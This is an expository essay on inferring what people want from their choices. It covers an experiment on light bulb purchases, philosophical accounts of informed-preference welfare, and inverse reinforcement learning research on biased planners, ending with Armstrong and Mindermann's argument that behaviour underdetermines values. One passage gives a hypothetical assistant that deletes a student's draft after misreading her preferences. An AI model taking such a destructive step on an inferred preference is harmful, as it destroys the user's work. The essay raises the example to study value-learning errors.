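An experimenter can give people information and see whether their own choices change, which avoids comparing people with different tastes. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with light bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb used a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent one and saved about $5 a year, but in 2010 only 28 per cent of the American household sockets that could take a fluorescent bulb had one. Supporters of a ban on incandescent bulbs argued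 that buyers were overlooking the cost of electricity, but buyers might also have preferred incandescent light.

In the online experiment, 1,533 participants each had $10 to spend. Most first made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescent bulbs at different prices. They then received some information and made the same 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of each participant's choices at random and sent them those bulbs, so people had a reason to choose what they wanted.

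The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. They saw a graph, heard the text read aloud and answered a question about the $40 difference. The control group learned about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Part of the treatment group also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up, which was meant to reduce the chance that people would buy them to please the experimenters. The results for this group did not differ significantly from those for the rest of the treatment group.

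When the two packages cost the same, 77 per cent of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for it, relative to the incandescent pack, by an average of $2.30. So some people had been undervaluing the fluorescent bulb, but almost a quarter still turned it down after learning what it would save them.

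Following the same people before and after informing them can reveal mistakes that cancel out in the total. If as many people overrate a bulb as underrate it, informing them all could leave its market share unchanged even though many of them switch. Allcott and Taubinsky found a milder version of this problem. When the bulbs' prices were nearly equal, the information raised the fluorescent bulb's market share about as much as a 94-cent discount would have, but the people who had been close to indifferent at those prices changed their valuations by an average of $2.11.

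Allcott and Taubinsky treat these changes as corrected mistakes by assuming that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it fully informed people and drew their attention to energy costs without affecting them in any other way. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, a participant might have switched because the screen made her feel wasteful, in which case the information changed what she cared about as well as what she knew.

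They also ran an experiment in a home improvement store, where information had no statistically significant effect on what people bought. Shoppers there may already have known the costs and so had no mistaken belief to correct, or they may have been too distracted to take in the new information, which would have left any mistaken belief in place.

Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that, under the pure nudge assumption, a subsidy of about $3 per fluorescent bulb would be best for consumers. A ban would do more harm than good in most versions of their analysis, because people who still want incandescent bulbs after being informed would lose more than the others would gain. They leave environmental costs out of their main calculation.

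The online experiment is a version of Hume's test for derivative desires in which participants' beliefs are corrected with information about running costs. Participants who switched had wanted incandescent bulbs partly because they had misjudged or ignored those costs. Those who did not switch had another reason, but it need not have been an ultimate end. They may have liked the light for its own sake, or they may have held some other false belief, such as that fluorescent bulbs cause headaches. The painkiller study applies the test less directly because it does not observe anyone losing a desire for Bayer. It instead uses what pharmacists buy to estimate what other shoppers would want if they knew more.

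### Welfare as informed preference

Both studies judge welfare by informed preferences, an approach philosophers and economists have developed in several forms. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) divides preference accounts of welfare into three groups: those based on a person's actual preferences, those based on her informed preferences, and those based on the ideal preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

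The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's welfare depends on her "true" preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy or malice. Other writers object that this exclusion confuses what is good for a person with what is morally good, since a spiteful man may benefit from his revenge even if nobody should help him get it.

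In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. This could remove desires that a single correction leaves in place. For example, a shopper may keep wanting Bayer out of habit after she learns that the pills are equivalent, but stop wanting it once she has thought about that fact often enough.

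In Peter Railton's version, the standard is what a person's fully informed self would want for her actual self. These two selves may need different things. Someone who knows everything about medicines has no use for a leaflet that explains them, but she would want her uninformed self to read it. In the placebo case, a fully informed adviser would not buy Bayer for herself, yet she might want her uninformed self to go on buying it if believing in the brand relieves her headaches at a reasonable price. Informed choice and informed advice can therefore differ, and the painkiller study covers only choice.

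James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) is Fumagalli's main example of a less demanding account. It bases welfare on the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their circumstances. To have an informed preference about aspirin, a shopper would need to know what is in the pills, but she would not need to know everything.

Some definitions also include self-control. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2022) describes informed and ideal preferences together as those people would have without limits on their information, cognitive ability or self-control. An observer who uses this definition must correct for limited self-control as well as false beliefs, and neither pharmacists' training nor a lesson on electricity costs is designed to do that.

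### Is the informed person still the same person?

Critics of these accounts doubt that a fully informed self could judge what is good for the actual person. Don Loeb argues that complete information would change someone so much that it is hard to see why her new motivations should matter to her old self's good. Connie Rosati argues that the actual person might not recognize the informed person's judgements as authoritative. A shy man, for example, might become bold if he vividly experienced every kind of life. His new preference for a public career would then be weak evidence of what is good for him as he actually is.

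David Sobel questions whether a single fully informed standpoint is possible. To compare two lives properly, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish life. Someone who has experienced many other ways of living cannot also know what it is like to be Amish and never have known anything else. If she forgot the other lives to find out, she would no longer have the information she needs to compare them.

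Fumagalli accepts that ideal preference accounts are untenable but argues that these objections do not apply to informed preference accounts. People can be more or less informed, and how much information they need can depend on the choice. This reply is convincing for painkillers, because learning that two pills contain the same ingredient does not make a shopper a different person. It is less convincing for decisions such as whether to have a child or join a religious order, where finding out what the options are like may change what a person cares about. People's choices also cannot show how much information is enough, so someone has to decide that separately.

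Another objection is that we often cannot work out a person's informed preferences, because her actual preferences conflict and there are several ways to reconcile them. Fumagalli replies that researchers can use evidence besides choices, such as factual questions that test whether people understand their options, and that a partial answer can still be useful. If the amount a person will pay for something varies with how a seller presents it, we may be able to find upper and lower limits without finding an exact figure. He also denies that the account requires a fully rational agent hidden inside each person.

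Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman object that preferring something, even when well informed, does not make it good for you. Hausman instead treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people. If people are trying to benefit themselves and judge well how to do so, what they prefer will usually be good for them. Fumagalli replies that these conditions often fail, and that it is hard to tell when they hold without a theory of welfare. He also argues that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to benefit people more than satisfying ill-informed ones. Hausman could accept this, so it does not show that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. The dispute makes little difference to someone who mistakenly pays extra for brand-name aspirin, because both views imply that she would probably be better off if she knew more.

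Johanna Thoma makes an objection that relies on a distinction like Hume's between ultimate ends and derivative desires. She argues that preferences between options often come from more fundamental desires about what those options are like, and that a preference can be mistaken in light of those desires. On her view, welfare would depend on the fundamental desires. Fumagalli replies that preference accounts can make a similar distinction, and that deliberation may properly change even the desires it starts from. He adds that fundamental desires can be vague. For example, a shopper's desire to feel better may not settle how much extra she should pay for a slightly more comforting box.

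### Knowing the facts and still paying more

Some people buy the brand even when they know the pills are equivalent. Among shoppers who named all five ingredients and fully agreed that store brands were just as safe, about 13 per cent of headache remedy purchases were national brands. In some of these cases, the store brand may have been out of stock, or someone else in the household may have done the shopping. Among 22 pharmacists who lived alone, national brands made up only 5 per cent of purchases, but this figure comes from just 109 transactions.

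The remaining purchases could have several explanations. One shopper may like the box her mother always bought and think it well worth $4.30. Another may know the ingredient is the same but distrust the factory because she remembers the 2006 recall of store-brand acetaminophen over possible metal fragments in some pills. A third may mean to buy the cheaper pills every time but reach for the familiar box when her head hurts.

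More information could change what the second shopper buys if her fear is unfounded. It would not help the third, who already knows enough but is weakly motivated. Yet a method that treats informed choice as the standard would count the third shopper's purchase as correct, just as it does the first's. Using doctors' smoking to measure the value of cigarettes would have the same problem, since a doctor can know the risks and still be unable to quit.

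Allcott and Taubinsky looked for signs of weak motivation by asking participants hypothetical questions about money now and later, which measured how strongly each person favoured the present. After accounting for other differences between participants, they found that those who favoured the present more did not value fluorescent bulbs less. However, everyone had to choose a bulb on the spot, so the experiment could not detect people who want a fluorescent bulb but keep putting off buying one.

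## Inferring taste, ignorance and temptation from a walker's route

Someone who keeps putting off a purchase chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, and an observer can notice this only by watching a series of choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers what a simulated walker wants from her route to lunch. Because she may be wrong about which restaurants are open and may give in to temptation on the way, the model estimates her beliefs and biases together with her tastes.

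### Two walks to lunch

The town is a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2. Alice sets out along the shortest road to the café, but stops at D2 on the way and eats donuts. This is a poor route whichever she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted donuts, she should have gone to D1, which is closer to where she started. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café, but takes a longer road that avoids D2 and passes the noodle shop.

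Alice may have meant to eat at the café and been tempted. Alternatively, she may have wanted donuts all along and either not known that D1 was open or preferred the donuts at D2. Beth may have taken the long road to avoid the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have set off for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café.

### Discounting and two kinds of planner

The model represents a walker's beliefs as probabilities, such as a 0.9 chance that the noodle shop is open, and she revises them when she sees the shop. She chooses each step by the noisy choice formula with a rationality coefficient β, which Evans and colleagues write as α.

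They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k measures how strongly the person favours the present. Suppose k is 1 and each step is a day. A person offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the second at $55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by thirty days, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, to her now, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44. She therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but when the thirtieth day comes she takes the $100. This reversal happens for any k above 0.1. It cannot happen under exponential discounting, the usual assumption in economics, because each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so the payment she prefers never changes.

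In the model, each restaurant gives the walker one reward when she arrives and another a step later. Suppose donuts are worth 10 to Alice on arrival and −6 a step later, when she regrets them, while the café is worth 5 on arrival and 5 a step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 in total and the donuts only 4. If k is 1 and walking carries no penalty, she values her options as follows.

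| Where she is | Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Café by the short road | 8 | 1.06 |
| Start | Café by the long road | 10 | 0.87 |
| Start | D1 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Start | D2 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Corner next to D2 | Café | 3 | 2.25 |
| Corner next to D2 | D2 | 1 | 3.00 |

A naive planner assumes that she will go on ranking her options as she does now. Alice is naive, so she heads for the café by the short road and unexpectedly changes her mind at the corner. A sophisticated planner predicts how her ranking will change. Beth has the same tastes as Alice, but she realizes that the short road would end at D2, which is worth only 0.68 to her at the start. The long road is worth 0.87, so she takes it.

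Both planners evaluate a step by simulating the choices that would follow it. The naive planner counts all delays from the present, even when she simulates a choice she will make later. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero at each future choice, because that choice will be immediate when she gets to it. Hume's remark that a good excites a more violent passion when it is near applies to both women, but only Beth, the sophisticated planner, takes this into account when she plans.

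### Working back from the route

To infer what a walker wants, the model considers many possible walkers. Each is a combination of tastes, beliefs, a value of k, a value of β and a type: no discounting, naive or sophisticated. For each one the model computes how likely she would be to take the observed route, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

The last term is the prior, meaning how probable the observer thought that kind of walker was before seeing the route. Evans and colleagues treated all values within fixed limits as equally probable.

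Suppose, using the illustrative numbers, that the observer knows what donuts are worth to Alice, that she is naive and that k is 1. If we ignore noise and split the café's value equally between its two rewards, her route implies that the café is worth between 7.7 and 13.3 to her in total. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to D1, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past D2. Beth's route narrows the range to between 9.3 and 13.3, because she accepted a longer walk. But these limits depend on k. If k were 3, Alice would turn off at D2 even if the café were worth 18 to her. A strong taste for the café combined with strong discounting produces the same route as a weaker taste with weaker discounting, so the observer cannot determine both from one walk.

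Inferences about beliefs and tastes depend on each other in the same way. If Beth was fairly sure that the closed noodle shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the route gives no information about whether she likes them.

### The wrong taste from noisy rationality

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume noisy rationality, which means that people have true beliefs, plan consistently and make only random errors. An observer who assumes this will misread Alice. Suppose he sets β at 1 and considers two possibilities equally likely: she values the café at 10 and donuts at 4, or the reverse.

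He learns nothing from Alice's first choice, since the short road leads to both a café and a donut store. At the corner, he calculates that a woman who preferred the café would turn off with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25 per cent, while a woman who preferred donuts would turn off 99.75 per cent of the time. If she turns off, he concludes that the odds are about 400 to 1 that she prefers donuts, although the café is worth more than twice as much to her. With the discounted values in the table, she turns off on about two days in three, so he becomes more confident of the wrong answer with each week he watches her.

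If he allows for naive discounting, he calculates that a woman who prefers the café would turn off 68 per cent of the time. Alice's route then fits either taste, so he needs other evidence, such as where she goes when the road does not pass a donut store.

Evans and colleagues give an example of three walks by one person, who eats at the donut store twice and once takes the long road to the café. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour suggests that she was avoiding temptation. A version without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and can explain the detour only as a random error.

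### What human judges made of the routes

The walkers are simulated, so their routes cannot show whether the model's inferences would be right about real people. Evans and colleagues instead compared its inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at working out each other's preferences in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier walks suggesting she preferred the café. They rated several explanations for the route from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk got lower ratings.

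The second experiment left out the earlier walks and the assurance about what the walker knew. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of a route like Alice's, and 40 did so for one like Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower. Temptation can explain these routes only if the values of the café and the donuts are within a narrow range, whereas many combinations of tastes would lead a walker who didn't know about D1 to go to D2.

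In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two visits to the donut store, and 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people in general may be evenly divided. The result is better evidence that people do not simply count visits than that they take temptation into account.

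Agreement with human judges is also a limited standard, since people may share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs alternatives. The model defines what Alice prefers as what she would choose without discounting. This is a normative assumption, like trusting what a man decides about the gym a week ahead over what he does on the night.

### Learning the bias from data

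Evans and colleagues had to choose in advance which biases to include. An observer who assumes the wrong bias can draw an absurd conclusion. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

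They therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The planner has to be restricted, because an unrestricted one could fit a person's choices to any reward function. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and tried adding each of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, so he can learn how she plans there and use this to infer her rewards elsewhere. In the other, he knows none of her rewards but assumes that she plans fairly well, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together.

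The demonstrators were simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. The others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, or either overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Each also had a noisy version. The first method learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred rewards for another 1,000, while the second had 8,000 demonstrations with no known rewards. To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan would earn. The table gives these scores as percentages, and the first row averages all twelve demonstrators.

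| Demonstrator | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns planner, some rewards known | Network learns planner, no rewards known | Exact calculation, assumes perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Perfect apart from noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
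| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either of the standard ones. The second method needed the assumption that people plan fairly well. Without initial training on a perfect planner, its average score fell from 86.4 per cent to 2.6.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learning the bias helped much less than using a network hurt, since a network plans only approximately. The last column supports this for demonstrators without noise, because even a naive walker usually ends up at a good location, which an exact calculation can identify. But the same calculation fails badly for several of the noisy demonstrators, and over all twelve it scores well below both learning methods. In these results, exact planning is therefore better only when the observer models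 the noise roughly correctly. All the results also come from simulations in which each demonstrator had one fixed bias, whereas a real person may be overconfident about deadlines and cautious about money.

### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that it is often easier to infer what a person wants when they are irrational than when they are perfectly rational, provided the observer knows how they are irrational.

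If someone always takes the better of two options, her choices show which one she prefers but not by how much. If she chooses noisily, with a β of 1, she takes the better option 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95 per cent of the time when it is worth 3 more. How often she errs therefore shows how strong her preference is, provided that the observer knows β. An observer who does not know β could mistake a weak preference for a high rate of error.

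Systematic biases can help for the same reason. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned well ahead merged between two cars however much he cared about speed. A short-sighted driver merged if he cared less about speed, but tried to overtake by going off the road if he cared a lot about it. For an observer who began with four equally likely reward functions, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the uncertainty, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none. Chan and colleagues found similar effects in small random environments and on a grid. There, every kind of irrationality they tried was more informative than perfect rationality at some level of severity, except a distorted sense of gains and losses.

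The advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. Suppose a short-sighted walker goes to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the distant reward is not much better than the near one. In simulations like this, he could do worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guess. But he often did much better than with noisy rationality when he knew the type of bias but not its strength, and even when he mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

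Chan and colleagues explain that they simulated all of their drivers and walkers because testing the method on real people would require knowing what those people want. An experimenter who inferred this from their behaviour or their reports would need her own assumptions about their biases, and an error in those assumptions would go unnoticed.

### How wrong the planner can be

Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of errors, so it matters which errors are harmless. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looks for necessary and sufficient conditions for a standard model to tolerate a given error. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to make the models more accurate, either by adding detail, as Evans and colleagues did, or by learning the planner from data. They had not established how much accuracy was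 enough. Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), extends the analysis to a wider class of models. It covers the three most common assumptions about the planner: perfect planning, noisy rationality and a variant in which the person also favours varied behaviour.

The walker example shows why it matters which kind of error the observer makes. If he assumes too high a β in a single noisy choice, he will underestimate how much better one option is than the other, but he will still rank them correctly. If he ignores Alice's discounting, he will rank the café and the donuts the wrong way round.

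### Methods in 2026

Noisy rationality is still a common assumption. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can learn from raw screen images in video games and estimates the uncertainty about the demonstrator's rewards. It relies on the standard formula for noisy choice, so its uncertainty estimates do not account for a possible systematic bias in the demonstrator. Other recent work changes what the observer assumes about the planner or lets the observer ask questions.

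People look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled this with several planners that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead. A second component estimates the mixture of planners a person uses in each situation. They applied the method to 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. In episodes not used to train it, the method predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

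These figures do not show that the new method was better at finding out what people wanted, because a program that imitated past actions without inferring any rewards predicted 69 and 79 per cent. The new method also inferred similar rewards to the standard one, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below those between repeated runs of the same method. Still, the inferred rewards did not always match what people did most often. In the crossing task, both methods inferred that participants would rather move forward than stand still in all ten kinds of situation examined, yet in six of them participants stood still more often.

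Another approach is to infer a set of possible reward functions rather than a single one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define the feasible set as every reward function under which a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount, ε. When several people share the same goal, the observer keeps only the reward functions that are feasible for all of them, so adding a person can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

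They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated walker knew about only one shortcut, so none came close to the best route. The researchers then measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the reward function they had inferred. The shortfall was 0.389 with one walker and 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on noisy choice, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these walkers went past most of the shortcuts.

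However, someone has to specify ε for each person. For Alice, an observer who sets it at zero will conclude that she likes donuts at least as much as the café. If he allows a shortfall of 6, which is how much she loses by choosing the donut, measured by her undiscounted values, his feasible set includes both her true taste and the opposite one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest adjusting ε by trial and error when it is unknown, but how far a person falls short of her own ends is part of what the observer was trying to find out.

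A robot can also ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but she sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes keeps her distance. Either she does not care about the laptop or she is too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient, so her behaviour depends on the product of how much she cares about the feature, θ, and how reliably she attends to it, β. If either is zero, the product is zero, so her demonstrations look the same in both cases. The man who stays at home presents the same difficulty, because his choice depends on both how much he values health and how much weight he gives it that night.

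The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and uses a language model to exclude those unlikely to matter to anyone. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. If she now keeps well away from the laptop, the robot infers that she already cared about it but hadn't been paying attention to it.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this request with two others. In one, the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and in the other it first showed what it had learned. Naming the neglected feature improved the inferred reward by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while the other two requests made it slightly worse. But the researchers had told all the participants that the laptop and the other three features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to them. Outside the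 laboratory, a person who had never cared about the laptop might start steering around it out of politeness because the robot had asked, and the robot would then wrongly infer that she cared about it.

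## Why perfect prediction does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if an observer knew what Alice would do in every situation she could ever face, her behaviour would still be consistent with her wanting anything at all. If they are right, more behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants, whether a robot asks for another demonstration or an observer waits to see where Alice eats tomorrow.

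Armstrong and Mindermann write p for a person's planner, R for her reward function and π for the policy that results, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R, like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten but doesn't know either number. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) compatible if p(R) = π, so all compatible pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

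### A woman who always takes cake

Suppose a woman takes cake whenever she can choose between cake and salad. The table gives three compatible pairs.

| Reading | What her planner does | Reward for cake | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of cake | Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational and averse to cake | Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
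| Indifferent, acting on a fixed rule | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate, because anyone who knows the policy can construct them mechanically. The observer can extend the first reading to her whole life by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else. On this reading, if she posts a letter to the wrong address, she wanted to post it there. The observer can construct the anti-rational reading by reversing the sign of every reward and assuming that she seeks the lowest one.

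The planner in the last row produces the same policy whatever the reward function is, so the observer could replace the reward function's zeros with any numbers. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem: for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling all her rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how she ranks the options. If the observer knows that she is perfectly rational, he can narrow down her rewards by watching her in enough different environments. This does not work if he does not know her planner, because each new environment only adds choices to her policy, and some planner will always fit the longer list.

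A complete policy also includes what a person would do while drunk, drugged or under threat. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer presses a button marked X, then presses a different button until the observer presses X again. We know the agent's whole program, but not whether pressing X gives the agent information relevant to its goal, changes the goal or interferes with its pursuit. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can take over a person's conduct. Her policy fits the reading that she then wants whatever the machine makes her do, but it also fits the reading that she still wants what she wanted before and is now acting against it.

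### How much an assistant could get wrong

The usual measure of how badly an assistant serves someone is regret, the difference between the highest total reward she could have had and the reward the assistant's policy gives her. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues proved a result about machines that see a corrupted version of their reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to an assistant that sees only a person's behaviour. Whatever policy π the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

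max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose the assistant must serve the woman either cake or salad, and knows only that she values each between −1 and 1. Its regret is greatest, at 2, if it serves a food she values at −1 when she values the other at 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret with these values is 1, whichever food she prefers. If it is more likely to serve one food, its expected regret is above 1 when she values that food at −1 and the other at 1.

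The same reasoning works in general. If we reverse the sign of the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst possible results, the best result becomes the worst. The assistant's regret under the original function plus its regret under the reversed one always equals that gap, so at least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more.

The regret bound describes the worst case. An assistant that thinks most people who eat cake like it will serve cake and will usually be right, but it didn't get that belief from the woman's choices. The bound is the least original part of the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. In the published reviews, one referee pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem and advised giving more attention to the argument about simplicity.

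### Why simpler explanations do not help

Results of this kind often disappear once we prefer simpler hypotheses. The anti-rational reading of the woman looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing.

Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are not much more complicated than the policy either, because each needs only a short addition to it. The rule-following reading adds "ignore the rewards and do what the policy says", and the cake-lover reading adds "score 1 for whatever the policy does, and pick the highest score". These pairs are therefore close to the simplest compatible pairs possible.

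A similar argument applies to any pair that gives a reasonable account of the woman's tastes and failings. If we negate both its planner and its reward function, the two changes cancel out. The new pair predicts the same behavior but implies that she wants the opposite of everything, and its program is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the rule-following reading, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still admit mixtures, such as a reading in which a woman follows a fixed rule in some situations and gets exactly what she wants in the rest.

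Scientists also face theories that no observation can distinguish. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could build the same bridge using either theory. The readings of the cake eater also predict the same choices, but an assistant would serve her cake if it accepted the first and keep cake away from her if it accepted the second.

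A comment on the same post gives a less artificial example. One observer thinks a person's coffee drinking is a mistake, because she would prefer not to need it. Another thinks her mistake is never having tried heroin, because she would happily go on taking it if she tried it. Each theory can fit everything she does, given a suitable account of her irrationality.

It is also unclear why we should act on the simplest theory when several fit equally well. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no evident connection between Occam's razor and good decisions. For the assistant, the harm of serving cake to someone who hates it may matter more than how many lines of code it takes to describe her preferences.

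### What the proofs leave open

The first theorem, the compatibility of the degenerate pairs and the regret bound all have complete proofs. The results about simplicity are also proved, but they depend on the choice of computer language. Someone could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of characters to write. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) reports a general version of this worry from the philosopher John Norton, who holds that short descriptions are a guide to truth only if we choose a language in which true claims are short.

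Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which turning any compatible pair into a degenerate one, or reversing its signs, adds at most a fixed amount c to the length of the program. They prove that the degenerate pairs are then within c of the simplest compatible pair in program length, and that the sign-reversed pair is within c of the original. They give no limit for c, but say it should seem intuitively low.

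The size of c matters because, in the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. If the reasonable pair were the shortest and its reversal took twenty more bits, the reversal would be about a million times less likely, and Occam's razor would give strong grounds for rejecting it. The NeurIPS referee raised a related problem, that the constant in the submitted draft could also be large, and asked for an upper limit on it.

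The argument therefore needs a further claim, that the reasonable pair is much more complicated than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much anchoring contributed to each person's valuation of each product, and do the same for every other bias.

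They add that people's judgements of what is rational vary with culture, the order of questions and the arguments they have just heard, so a reasonable pair must contain information about whoever is judging as well as about the woman. Philosophers and economists have long studied human rationality, but nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring a reasonable pair from behaviour.

These considerations lend the conjecture some support but don't establish it. A reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because the policy is complicated too. For example, a list of a chess player's moves in every possible position would be enormously long, and the shortest program that reproduces it might search for checkmate while making her characteristic oversights. That program would already contain a reasonable planner and a reasonable goal. The degenerate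 pairs would have to include it and add an instruction to copy it, so Occam's razor would favour the reasonable pair, though perhaps by only a few bits.

Whether people resemble this chess player depends on how their brains produce behaviour. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue that they do not. It proposes that people act by completing patterns they have learned from social life, and that maximizing rewards is one of the norms they can learn. On this theory, preferences result from this process and do not cause behaviour. The woman takes cake because that is what someone like her does at a party. This explanation is close to the rule-following reading, but the paper proposes it as a serious hypothesis about human psychology.

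### Is this Hume's gap between is and ought?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a problem Hume raised in the *Treatise*. Hume objected to writers who move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, the woman's behaviour corresponds to what is, and her reward function to what ought to be.

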